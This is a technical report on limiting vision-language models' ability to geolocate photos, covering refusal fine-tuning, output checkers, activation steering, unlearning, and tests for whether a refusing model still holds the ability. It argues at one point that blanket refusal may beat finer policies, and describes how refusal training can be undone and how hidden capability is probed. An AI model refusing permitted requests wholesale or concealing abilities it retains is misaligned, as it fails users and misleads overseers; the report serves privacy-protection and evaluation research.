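The model keeps its ability to infer the location because an instruction changes its input but not its weights. The instruction can affect what the model computes in that conversation, as Locatelli and colleagues found when different prompts strengthened or weakened the location signal. But in a new conversation without the instruction, the model can place the balcony as well as before.

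### Fine-tuning for refusal or granularity

Fine-tuning builds the restriction into the weights, so it no longer depends on an instruction in the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained such a model for comparison. They first had GPT-4o-mini write 605 example answers, giving it the level that annotators had chosen for each one. For level A, it had to decline, mention privacy, and express "a decision to withhold, not an inability to recognize the image." For level B it named only the country, and for level C it named the site.

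They then trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, in the attention layers of each VLM's language model. The VLM received the photo and the question and learned to produce the example answer. It never saw the label, so it had to learn from the photo how much to say.

This training doesn't push the model to lose its knowledge of places. The fine-tuned model must still answer "Portugal" for some photos and name a monument for others, which requires inferring the location. The adapters sit outside the vision encoder, so the encoder extracts the same cues as before. Removing the adapters restores the original model, and further training can undo the refusals even when the developer has merged the adapters into the weights.

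Fine-tuning is also inflexible. Chen and colleagues point out that each disclosure policy may require its own fine-tuned model. A newsroom that wants exact locations and a school that wants only countries could not easily share a model.

### A separate model that checks

A developer can also leave the VLM unchanged and use a second model to check requests or answers. A request checker examines the question, and possibly the photo, to decide whether the VLM should receive them. If it blocks a request, the VLM never starts, but any request it lets through reaches an unrestricted model. An answer checker examines the reply before the user sees it. By then the VLM has already inferred Lisbon and written it down, so the checker can only keep the user from seeing it.

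GPTGeoChat tested how well models can check answers for location information. Mendes and colleagues found that prompted commercial models and models they had fine-tuned for the task were about equally good at detecting when a conversation had revealed a country or city. Fine-tuning on labelled examples appeared to be necessary for detecting finer details, such as the name of a restaurant or building.

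This is probably because a city's name is easy to recognise as a location, while what a small detail reveals depends on the place. If the whole shop sign were legible in the balcony photo, a reply that repeated the shop's name could identify the street without containing anything that looks like an address.

An answer checker that reads only text can enforce a fixed limit, but it can't determine whether that limit is right for a particular photo. "This is Lisbon" may be fine for a postcard view but too revealing for a photo of someone's balcony. A checker that adapts to the photo has to process the image and make the same judgement that annotators made for VLM-GeoPrivacy. No model in the multiple-choice test made that judgement correctly more than 66.6% of the time.

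### Steering the hidden states

A language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. Steering adds another list of numbers to these states while the model writes, which shifts the answer towards a chosen behaviour. The simplest version adds the same list for every photo. Chen and colleagues found that this cut over-disclosure on Qwen3.5-4B from 43.6% to 34.7% but raised under-disclosure from 9.1% to 15.3%.

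The paper's own method, route-and-steer, first estimates how much location detail the photo warrants, then chooses how to steer the model. It uses 717 labelled photos for setup.

1. **Read the state before the answer.** Run the model on the photo and question, and stop before it writes anything. Take the hidden state h of the last prompt token at a chosen layer.

2. **Build a scale.** Average h over the setup photos with each label to get μA, μB and μC. Then combine the direction from B to A with the direction from C to B:

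   a = unit(unit(μA − μB) + unit(μB − μC)),

   where unit() rescales a list of numbers to length 1.

3. **Place the new photo on the scale.** Its score is

   u = (h − h̄) · a,

   where h̄ is the average of h over all the setup photos. A higher score means that the photo calls for more restraint.

4. **Choose a route.** Two cut-off points, τAB and τBC, divide the scale. The route is A if u ≥ τAB, B if τBC ≤ u < τAB, and C if u < τBC.

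5. **Prepare the pushes.** Let the unmodified model answer the setup questions and have GPT-4o-mini judge the level of each answer. Average the hidden states over the words of the answers at each level to get mA, mB and mC. The pushes are

   vA = mA − mB and vC = mC − mB.

6. **Steer.** While the model writes, replace its hidden state s at a chosen layer with

   s + αA vA on route A, s on route B, or s + αC vC on route C,

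   where αA and αC set the strength.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the cut-offs are about 0.37 and 0.06, and αA is 2.5. If the balcony photo scored 0.5, the method would take route A and add 2.5 times vA at every step, moving the model towards the states in which it normally declines. If the photo scored 0.2, the method would not change the answer.

A single scale makes sense only if moving from A to B changes the hidden state in roughly the same way as moving from B to C. Chen and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the best layer, the similarity was 0.88 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.55 and 0.93 in the other three models.

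The score u and a probe trained on these hidden states both estimate the appropriate level of disclosure, not the location. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe picked the right level for 57.6% of photos, while the model's answers matched the right level for 47.3%. The hidden states therefore contain information about what the model should disclose that its answers don't reflect.

But this isn't evidence that the model knows where the photo was taken. The probe could rely on a face, a bedroom or a protest banner. A photo of a child in front of a blank wall belongs at level A even though nobody could tell where it was taken. Testing whether a model has inferred that a photo was taken in Lisbon requires a probe for places, like those of Locatelli and colleagues.

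Route-and-steer doesn't change any of the model's weights, the encoder's features, or anything computed in the layers before the push. Without the push, the model gives its original answer. Chen and colleagues measured only what the steered models wrote, so it remains open whether someone could still read the location from the steered states.

### The trade-off on one model

Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B allow a direct comparison of most of these options. For the last two rows, they replaced one part of route-and-steer.

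| Method | Matched the label | Over-disclosed | Under-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Policy in the system prompt | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Same push for every photo | 50.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Route-and-steer | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Chosen route, given as a written instruction | 65.4% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| Steering with the annotators' labels as routes | 73.9% | 25.7% | 0.4% |

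Fine-tuning over-discloses far less often than route-and-steer (13.2 versus 30.7 times per 100 photos) but withholds too much about twice as often (22.6 versus 10.8). It therefore prevents 17.5 over-disclosures per 100 photos but adds 11.8 under-disclosures. A developer would prefer route-and-steer only if an unnecessary refusal seemed more than about one and a half times as bad as revealing too much.

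A model that refused all questions would never over-disclose and would under-disclose on 59.7% of these photos. When w is above about 2.8, the same sum is lower for this crude policy than for any method in the table. Many people would choose a w that high, because they would say that helping a stalker find a home is more than three times as bad as refusing to name a monument.

Two things weaken that conclusion. Yang and colleagues selected photos with sensitive content, so ordinary uploads probably include more landmarks and landscapes, for which blanket refusal would withhold more useful answers. The sum also counts every over-disclosure equally, whether the model reveals a country or a street address.

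Telling Qwen3.5-4B the chosen level in words worked better than steering it, and matched the labels slightly more often than fine-tuning did. Steering worked better than the written instruction on the other three models, which are older, plausibly because Qwen3.5-4B follows instructions better. If so, developers of capable models may gain more from judging each photo well than from intervening in the hidden states.

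That judgement is still a major source of error. On Qwen3.5-4B, the router chose the correct level for 65.0% of photos. Using the annotators' labels instead almost eliminated under-disclosure, but over-disclosure stayed at 25.7%. Judging by these figures, the model still gave exact locations for about half of the level B photos, as expected, since route-and-steer adds no push on route B.

Results on another collection, DoxBench, are weaker. Chen and colleagues set up the method again with some of its photos and tested it on 101 others. Qwen3.5-4B's match rate rose from 13.9% to 37.0%, and the best of the four models reached 44.0%. But refusing everything would have matched 64%, because 65 of the 101 photos belonged at level A.

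### The cost to users

The main drawback of an output-level restriction is that the model refuses some legitimate requests and answers some sensitive ones. A tourist might be unable to learn the name of a monument, while someone else obtains the city where a stranger took a family photo. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B would answer less precisely than warranted for about 23 in 100 of the benchmark's photos, and more precisely than warranted for 13.

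Some legitimate requests would fail even if a model matched every label, because the labels depend on the photo, not on who is asking. A photo of a protest belongs at level A both for a reporter checking whether footage is real and for someone trying to identify the participants. A developer could make exceptions for verified users, but a model given only a photo and a question can't reliably tell these people apart.

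By contrast, the restricted models keep most of their scene understanding. Chen and colleagues tested them on the general benchmarks VQAv2 (questions about everyday photos), TextVQA (reading text in images), and MMMU (academic subjects).

| Qwen3.5-4B | VQAv2 | TextVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 81.35 | 81.60 | 45.24 |
| Policy in the system prompt | 80.45 | 79.55 | 50.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.10 | 80.20 | 44.76 |
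| Route-and-steer | 80.40 | 80.80 | 43.81 |

Each test had only 200 or 210 questions, so a difference of one or two points is just a few answers. Across all four models and three benchmarks, the loss from route-and-steer was less than 3 points in 11 of 12 cases and 4.29 points in the other. None of the benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can still recognise a jacaranda or a licence plate format, but the TextVQA scores suggest that it can still read shop signs.

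InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, is the exception. Fine-tuning reduced its VQAv2 score from 75.60 to 43.85, and the policy in the system prompt reduced it to 8.55. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so the drop to 8.55 can't mean that the model lost its ability to interpret scenes. It may have applied the privacy policy to ordinary questions, or the longer prompt may have disrupted its answers. Fine-tuning could also have changed only how the model responds, although training on 605 narrow examples may have damaged the underlying ability. Developers should therefore test unrelated questions after adding a restriction, but a lower score alone doesn't confirm the entanglement argument.

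### What developers say they do

OpenAI made its best-known statement on the subject in April 2025, after users discovered how well its o3 and o4-mini models could locate photos. In a reply to TechCrunch, reproduced in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo*, the company said it had worked to train its models to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information", had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. It also listed identifying locations in emergency response as a benefit of the models. Heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* notes that OpenAI's announcement of the models' image reasoning didn't explicitly mention localization.

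In a separate account of its privacy measures, OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for certain private or sensitive information, including public data about individuals.

Neither description is a promise to withhold a photo's location. PetaPixel objects that a stalker can get everything they need from a picture without the model revealing anything that counts as private or sensitive. Its example is a holiday photo by the Vox writer Kelsey Piper. The photo showed only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, but o3 correctly guessed where she had taken it. To cover this case, a rule about private information would have to treat the location of an ordinary beach as private because of who might be staying there, and nothing in the photo indicates who that is.

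In Yang and colleagues' test, o4-mini over-disclosed on 47.6% of photos, but it often refused to answer in Grainge and colleagues' test. The two teams used different photos and prompts. Yang and colleagues told the model it was an expert in geolocating images and let it choose the level of detail, which may have made it more willing to answer. They also accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's programming interface, so their results may not reflect any extra safeguards in the ChatGPT app. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model refuses in general.

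Anthropic's public account is less specific about photos. In its September 2026 report on targeting and weapons, Anthropic introduces new classifiers as a response to misuse for both surveillance and conventional weapons development, but when it describes what they block, it mentions only requests related to weapons development. The report therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic blocks requests to locate a photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models were among the most accurate in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, so they evidently don't refuse all such requests.

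## Removing the ability to infer location

The alternative to controlling a model's answers is to make it unable to infer the location. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to make a model unlearn photo geolocation. Researchers who want to protect people's locations have tried to control models' answers or alter the photos. *GeoCloak* (2026), for example, presents a tool that uses one model to find the revealing details in a photo, then removes or replaces them, or adds other details, to mislead different models. The evidence on removal comes from experiments in which researchers made models forget people, facts or a school subject, so a developer has to judge how much of it applies to a skill like geolocation.

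### Three things to remove

To locate the balcony photo precisely, a model needs features that represent the cues, associations between those cues and places, and knowledge of particular places, such as what a certain Lisbon street looks like. A developer can try to remove any of these.

| Removed | What the model could still do | What it could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Location information in the encoder's features | Describe whatever the edit spared, perhaps a balcony and a parked car | Infer Lisbon, and also give at least one of the answers that point there, such as the text on the sign |
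| Links from cues to places | Read "elaria", describe the plate, name the jacaranda | Conclude that they point to Portugal |
| Facts about particular places | Say "Portugal", and perhaps "Lisbon" | Match the building opposite to a street |

The entanglement argument counts most directly against erasing location from the features, though this looks like the most thorough approach. Removing the links between visual details and places comes closest to what the developer wants, since the model would still describe the photo in full. But it is hard to decide how many links to remove, because users want many of them for other reasons. If the developer removes only the link from plate formats to countries, the model can still use the sign to narrow the answer to a few countries.

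Facts about particular places are the easiest to list, and they most resemble what researchers have already made models forget. But removing them protects only the listed places, so a model that has forgotten everything about one street can still recognise the next one.

### Leaving the material out of training

The cleanest way to prevent a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into two non-overlapping sets, D_forget and D_rest. The ideal is a model trained from scratch on D_rest alone. Retraining an existing large model this way is usually too expensive, but a developer who is about to train a new one can still filter the data.

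Nobody can identify D_forget for geolocation. Jay and colleagues found that general-purpose models locate photos well without specific training for it, so there is no geolocation dataset to remove. The skill presumably comes from millions of items such as holiday photos with "Lisbon" in the caption, articles about jacarandas and forum posts about number plates, which also teach the model other things. A developer could strip coordinates and place names from captions and exclude guides for GeoGuessr players. That might weaken the location signal a good deal, since Locatelli and colleagues found much more of it in encoders that learned from captions than in image-only encoders. But the model would probably also stop recognising famous buildings by name, and the best image-only encoder still held plenty of location information about streets. The language model would also continue to learn geography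 from text.

Filters also miss some of what they are meant to catch. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) sorted Wikipedia articles by topic to separate biology from everything else. They suspect that the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment still contained unlabeled biology. Clues about location are surely more scattered than biology is.

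### Changing a trained model

Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it a little further. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, gives a general objective. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_retain(D_r; θ) + λ L_forget(D_f; θ).

D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. L_retain grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, and L_forget is large while the model still gives the answers it should forget. λ sets the balance between the two losses. If it is too small, the model forgets little, and if it is too large, forgetting damages the model's other abilities. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_forget.

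**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training in reverse. The developer shows the model the balcony photo, asks where it was taken, and changes the weights so that "Lisbon" becomes less likely. These changes don't get smaller as "Lisbon" becomes less likely, so they can keep damaging other abilities after the model has stopped giving that answer.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** fixes this by comparing the model with its former self. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning. The forget loss is the average of

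−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p / p₀)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the push fades. Differentiating this with respect to log p gives the strength of the push, which for β = 1 is 2p / (p + p₀). At the start p equals p₀ and the strength is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. Once the probability of "Lisbon" has fallen from 60% to 6%, the strength is only 0.18.

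Neither method gives the model a replacement answer, so it may answer "Porto" instead of "Lisbon". *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a first training stage that supplies one. The original model captions an image of a dog, the researchers change "dog" to something like "rabbit", and they train on the altered caption so that the vision encoder no longer ties the image to the concept. The geolocation version would pair the balcony photo with "a balcony in Oslo". This would teach the model the false claim that jacarandas grow in Oslo, rather than make it unable to infer the location.

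In *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) give a frozen copy of the model a noisy or blank image and an instruction to forget. They then train the model to answer the intact image the way the copy did, so they don't have to invent a false answer. In one test on personal profiles, the overlap between the model's answers and the facts it should forget fell from 0.571 to 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same measure fell by 0.055 on the data it was meant to retain. For geolocation, the model would learn to answer "Where is this?" as if it couldn't see the photo. Successful removal should produce that behaviour, but a model could also learn it for that question alone and still be able to infer the location.

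**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** pushes the model's internal activations for forget examples towards a random direction at a chosen layer, and keeps those for retain examples close to their original values. When a user asks where the balcony is, later layers then receive something close to noise. The developer has to include other questions about the same photo in the retain set, or the model may also lose the ability to describe the balcony.

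**Linear concept erasure** removes a direction from the features themselves. If w is a direction of length 1 that a probe uses to read off the location, the simplest version replaces the features f with

f′ = f − (f · w) w.

Better versions, such as INLP and LEACE, prevent any linear classifier from recovering a concept's labels. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) applies them to systems that recognise a known place from a new photo, but for the opposite purpose. It removes variation due to the conditions in which the photo was taken, to make the place easier to distinguish.

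Erasing location from the image features would mean removing more than one direction. Latitude and longitude need two, and hiding the labels of 200 countries could need up to 199. The features have 768 dimensions in the CLIP model that Locatelli and colleagues probed, so hiding the country could remove about a quarter of them. This would guarantee only that a linear classifier can't recover the country, and the language model that reads the features is not linear, so it might still infer the country.

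### What would go in the two sets

The forget set for unlearning a person contains photos of that person, questions about them and the correct answers. A forget set for geolocation would contain photos from around the world, each with the question of where it was taken and the correct answer at every level of precision. The retain set would need ordinary image tests, text-only geography questions, and other questions about the same photos, such as what colour the car is or what the sign says.

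*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the forget photos twice in this way to make models forget people. It trains the model to stop answering "Where does this person live?" and to keep its old answer to "What color is this person's hair?" This works because hair colour reveals very little about where someone lives. In the balcony photo, the equivalent questions are about the language of the sign and the species of the tree, which are the evidence for Lisbon. The training would have to preserve that evidence while stopping the model from drawing the conclusion. That isn't impossible, but it requires a much more precise change to the model.

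A list of people is also finite, whereas geolocation covers photos that nobody has taken yet. A model might forget the locations of all 10,000 photos in a forget set and still correctly place the next one it sees. The developer needs the forgetting to generalise to new photos, but not so far that the model stops connecting a picture of a temple with Japan when a student asks about its architecture. Someone has to decide where that limit lies, including whether an answer as broad as "southern Europe" is too specific.

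Removal is also even less selective than the fixed limits that Yang and colleagues criticise. An emergency service and a stalker would get the same useless answer, and no setting could restore the ability for either of them.

Finally, developers would find it hard to know when to stop unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues trained a comparison model on data without biology. They ended each unlearning run soon after the unlearned model did worse on biology than the comparison model, because further losses would be damage rather than forgetting. A developer can't train a similar comparison model for geolocation without being able to identify D_forget, the data to be forgotten.

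### Side effects when models forget people

Personal identity is among the best-studied targets for unlearning in VLMs. Ko and colleagues first looked for where LLaVA-1.5-7B stores information about people. In one test, they swapped a person's photo for someone else's so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which ones brought it back. The strongest effect for photos came from the MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in layers 7 to 12 of the language model, while for names it came from layers 0 to 5.

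They also copied weights from a model that had learned the people into one that hadn't. The MLP weights alone restored about 80% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together. They then compared the weights that matter for questions about a person's life with those that matter for questions about what is visible in the photo. The two sets overlapped most in the vision encoder and in the projector that connects it to the language model, and least in the language model's MLPs.

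Unlearning was confined to a few MLP layers, and the questions about visible attributes were added. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of the three methods had a separate retain set.

| Method | Correct about forgotten people | Correct about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| NPO | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| Localised unlearning | 36.0% | 74.9% |

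The localised method made the model forget the most and did the least damage, though scores on people it was supposed to remember still fell by 8.5 points. Afterwards, 98% of the model's answers about forgotten people were still of the right kind, such as a place in reply to a "where" question. Ko and colleagues count this as success because it shows that the model hasn't collapsed. In geolocation, a model that behaved this way would fluently name the wrong place, such as "Porto" for the balcony in Lisbon.

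If removing knowledge about places works like removing knowledge about people, a developer should leave the encoder unchanged and target the links in the language model. But much location information is already readable in the encoder, whereas a person's biography isn't visible in their face. Nobody seems to have repeated the overlap test with "Where was this taken?" as the question to forget. It would be an inexpensive first experiment for anyone considering removal.

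Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, draw the line elsewhere. Their method should stop a model from recognising someone in a photo but preserve what it knows about that person in text. For each weight, they estimate its importance for the target and for everything they want to keep, using the squared gradient of the loss. The forget loss may change a weight only if

importance for the target / importance for the rest ≥ 1.

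Huo and colleagues' method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people from 45.8% to 31.2%. Accuracy fell less on text questions about the same people, from 38.4% to 34.2%, and on image questions about other people, from 45.2% to 44.2%. Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy on image questions about the forgotten people only to 43.2%, but reduced accuracy on text questions about them to 32.5%, so it mostly damaged the text knowledge it should have preserved. On a second benchmark, CLEAR, Huo and colleagues' method removed more but also did more harm. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 36.2% on the faces to be forgotten and from 54.0% to 46.6% on those to be retained.

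Most of the people in these experiments were fictional. The researchers added information about them to the models by fine-tuning, then removed it. Models learn about places throughout training and from many kinds of material, so removing that knowledge would probably have side effects at least as severe as these.

Some details about a person also survive unlearning more often than others. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports that at least one route still led to a person's nationality 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.0% for address and 30.7% for ID number. Guessing must explain some of the gap, because there are far fewer nationalities than addresses. The paper's explanation is that many people share a nationality, so the retained examples keep reinforcing it. Similarly, a developer would want a model to keep answering many questions whose answer is "Portugal",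 but almost none whose answer is the name of a small street. Unlearning would therefore probably remove exact sites more easily than countries, as the entanglement argument also predicts.

### Forgetting in text and forgetting in images

A VLM can reach the same fact from a name or from a picture. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether unlearning one route closes the other. They chose 250 real people, landmarks, countries, films and other things that the models already recognised both ways. They then trained models to forget facts about them, either through text alone or through text with images, and asked 11,906 questions in both forms. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B after NPO on all of its weights:

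| Trained to forget with | Correct when asked in text | Correct when asked with an image |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Text and images | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Text-only unlearning appears effective when questions are asked in text, but less so when they include a picture. Unlearning with images carries over to text somewhat better, and this held for all four methods tested. A developer who removes geography facts through text should therefore expect the model to keep much of its ability to place photos. Models could also often still recall the forgotten facts when questions were reworded or needed an extra step.

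The side effects were substantial. When the training included images, NPO cut accuracy by 37.4 points on the forgotten facts and by 14.7 points on facts about related things. Training small LoRA adapters instead of all the weights cut accuracy by 24.2 and 7.1 points. The LoRA version forgot less, but it forgot about 3.4 points for each point lost on related facts, compared with 2.5 when all the weights were trained. The LoRA versions mostly kept their general abilities. Scores for reading text in images changed by less than a point, but gradient ascent lowered the score on a science test from 74.3 to about 68.5.

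These are the closest published results to geolocation, since they concern real knowledge and their targets include landmarks and countries. But they only involve linking a known thing to a fact about it, such as recognising a famous tower and recalling its city. That is a small part of geolocation, and nothing in the balcony photo is famous.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, seem at first to contradict this. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to unlearn unsafe replies to image questions, and text descriptions of the images often worked better than the images themselves. On a combined score for forgetting and usefulness, training with images and text scored 0.524, text alone 0.575, and a mixture 0.847. For the mixture, they converted to text only the examples that put the most pressure on the visual side of the model.

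The difference probably lies in the target. An unsafe reply is a matter of language, and Yao and colleagues counted a refusal or an irrelevant answer as success. By that standard, a model that has only learned to decline scores as well as one that has forgotten, so the result may be better evidence of output-level restriction than of removal. They also warn that text-only unlearning can weaken a model's grasp of the image when the target depends on visual evidence, as geolocation does.

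Breaking every direct link from images to places isn't enough either, because a model that keeps its text knowledge can still describe a photo and reason from the description. Huo and colleagues break the link between a face and a name. The text knowledge they preserve is of little use to someone who has only a photo, because a description of a face rarely identifies anybody, but a description of a street often identifies the place. The model can write "Portuguese sign, jacaranda, blue strip on the left of the plate" and infer Portugal, perhaps Lisbon. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the model's text knowledge of which details belong to which places, which is the geography that users ask about.

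### Entanglement as a matter of degree

A defender of removal can answer the entanglement argument by saying that today's models mix place knowledge with everything else because nobody trained them to keep it separate. The idea that such mixing makes unlearning harder is old, but Wybitul and colleagues say they ran the first controlled test of it. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, either of which alone could have caused the differences in results. Wybitul and colleagues kept both fixed and varied only the model.

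Researchers trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The topic to be forgotten was biology, about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. During special training steps, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, which were switched off for a random tenth of the other articles. The six models used these steps for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. By three measures, biology and other texts lay further apart in the final layer of models that used more of these steps, with the largest increase between 40% and 60%.

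Wybitul and colleagues then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, running each configuration five times. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A weighted form of gradient ascent did about four times as much damage in the ordinary model as in the best-separated models. The ratio was about the same with RMU, although RMU did very little damage overall. The third method pushes all the weights away from their old values while training on the retain set. It did only 1.3 times as much damage in the ordinary model as in the best-separated models, and the error ranges overlapped.

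Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special steps may have changed more than entanglement, so the design can't isolate its effect. The models are also tiny and handle only text. Still, the effect went in the same direction for all three methods, which is hard to explain unless entanglement matters and training can change it. Performance fell more in subjects close to biology, such as medicine, than in distant ones. This suggests that removing geolocation could also harm a model's knowledge of closely related subjects, such as language, plants, architecture, traffic and climate.

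Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, offer a way to measure entanglement in a model that already exists. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the retain loss changes by approximately

ΔL_retain ≈ ∇L_retain · Δθ,

where ∇L_retain is the gradient, the direction in which the retain loss rises fastest. The product is zero when the change is at right angles to the gradient. Their method therefore splits each forgetting step into a part that lies along the gradients of the retain examples and a part at right angles to them, and it drops the first. If the forgetting step is (3, 4) and the retain gradient points along the first axis, the method keeps (0, 4). The size of the dropped part, here 3, is their measure of entanglement. In tests on text models, adding this step to a variant of NPO improved a measure of forgetting by up to 62% and the corresponding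 measure of retention by 31%.

The guarantee covers only small steps and the examples the developer chose to retain. If no retain example asks about tree species, the update could impair the model's ability to name the jacaranda. But a developer could use the measure to quantify the dispute. For the balcony photo, they could compute how much of the step that suppresses "Lisbon" lies along the gradients for reading the sign and naming the tree. A small share would mean that, in that model, the links from these cues to places are fairly separate from the ability to recognize the cues, however much the cues themselves reveal about the location.

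This doesn't refute the derivation behind the entanglement argument, which concerns what can be inferred from the features. But training might separate the model's knowledge of places from its other knowledge, so that a developer could remove it without doing too much damage to the model's other abilities. That seems most plausible for narrow knowledge such as license plate formats.

The separation also has to happen during training, so it can't help with a model that is already in use. Someone also has to decide which examples go to the reserved part of the network. Wikipedia's topic labels were used to decide this for biology, but no such label exists for a holiday photo with "Lisbon" in its caption, which teaches the model both what a tram looks like and that Lisbon has trams.

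## Testing whether a silent model still knows

If a model stops naming locations after a developer tries to remove its ability to infer them, the removal may have worked, or the model may only have learned not to answer. An auditor has the same uncertainty when another company's model refuses. Before turning to indirect questions or retraining, a tester can compare the model with its unrestricted version, give it multiple-choice questions, train a probe on its features, and read any reasoning it shows.

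### Why the reply is weak evidence

A refusal reveals little about ability because it can have many causes. In Bellingcat's test, a Mistral model declined to answer, citing "insufficient information in image to identify location". The photo may have lacked enough information, the model may have been trained to decline tactfully, or its guess may have been too uncertain to give. Postma and Ramalho don't identify the cause. If another model had located the same photo, that would show that the photo contained enough information, but not that Mistral's model could use it.

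A missing answer may not be a refusal. In the same test, Kimi-k2.6 left out the coordinates for one photo, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on one, possibly because of a technical fault.

Vague answers are just as ambiguous. A model might output "somewhere in southern Europe" for the balcony photo because it can't narrow the location down further, or because it inferred Lisbon but its developer allows it to name only regions.

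Even a wrong answer does not prove that a VLM doesn't know the location, because the model can fail to report information that a probe recovers from its features. For that reason, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) cautions against inferring from poor accuracy that the features lack the information. A model might answer "Porto" because it recalled the wrong fact, or because unlearning taught it a false answer without removing the true one.

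### Comparison with the unrestricted model

The simplest test is to ask an unrestricted version of the model about the same photos. If the restriction is a system prompt, a separate checker or a removable adapter, the developer can switch it off. If the model then reliably identifies a photo's location, it could have done so all along, since its underlying weights are the same.

If the restriction changed the weights, comparing the restricted model with the original shows only how much ability there was to lose. If the original model placed 600 of 1,000 photos in the right country and the restricted one places none, the restriction may have removed the ability or only taught the model not to answer. The developer still needs the comparison, because without it they might attribute to the restriction an inability that the original model already had. Photos that the original model couldn't place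 are of little use in the later tests.

Outsiders often can't get the unrestricted version of a commercial model. An older model from the same company is a poor substitute, because it may have learned different things about places.

### Multiple-choice questions scored against chance

A model that won't answer "Where is this?" may still choose from a list. The tester shows it each photo with four countries, one of them correct, and asks for the letter of the correct one. A model with no information about the location should be right about 25% of the time.

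The following example is invented. A model declines to give a location for 950 of 1,000 photos, or 95%. When it has to choose among four countries for each of the same photos, it picks the right one 820 times, or 82%. Guessing would give 250 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 14,

so luck can't explain the result. The 50 photos that the model was willing to locate can't explain it either. Even if it chose correctly for all 50, it was also right about at least 770 of the 950 it had declined, or 81%.

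A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the model knows. If it knows the country for a share k of the photos and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

Setting this equal to 0.82 gives k = 0.76. The true share could be lower, because partial knowledge also raises the score. For example, a model that can rule out two of the four countries will be right half the time.

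The result shows knowledge of the country, not of the street. If the options are Portugal, Japan, Kenya and Canada, it might not show even that, since recognising southern Europe would be enough to pick Portugal. Portugal, Spain, Italy and Greece would make a better test. Testing for knowledge of the street would require offering options from the same neighbourhood, or asking for coordinates and measuring the error.

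The tester also has to repeat the questions without the photos, because models can often beat chance using the text alone. *OmniVCBench* (2026) is a biology benchmark with six options per question, so chance is 16.7%. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them. The commercial models in *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, about twice the chance rate. Their correct answers typically came from eliminating options, knowing the subject or guessing.

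If a multiple-choice geolocation test takes its correct countries from a photo-sharing site and its wrong ones from a list of all countries, France will often appear beside Chad and Nauru. A model could then do well by choosing the country that tourists photograph most. The tester can avoid this by drawing the wrong options from the same pool as the right ones.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes four versions of each question: complete, without the question text, without the image, and with only the options. Geolocation uses the same question every time, so the important control is removing the photo. But a single run without photos can miss patterns that a model could learn through training. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for these by training a model on part of a test's text, without images, and scoring it on the rest. On one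 benchmark of spatial questions, this raised the model's score by 17.9 points.

With these controls, the invented model's results might look like this:

| Invented test | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four nearby countries, with the photo | 82% | 25% |
| Four nearby countries, without the photo | 27% | 25% |
| Four streets in the same city, with the photo | 26% | 25% |

The photos clearly helped the model choose a country, but there is no sign that they helped it choose a street.

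A score near chance is harder to interpret. A model that has learned not to give locations might always choose option A, which scores 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Checking which letters it chose would reveal this. A score far below chance is evidence of knowledge. If the invented model had been right only 50 times out of 1,000, it would have been avoiding the correct country, and it would need some information about which country was correct to do that.

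### Training a probe for places

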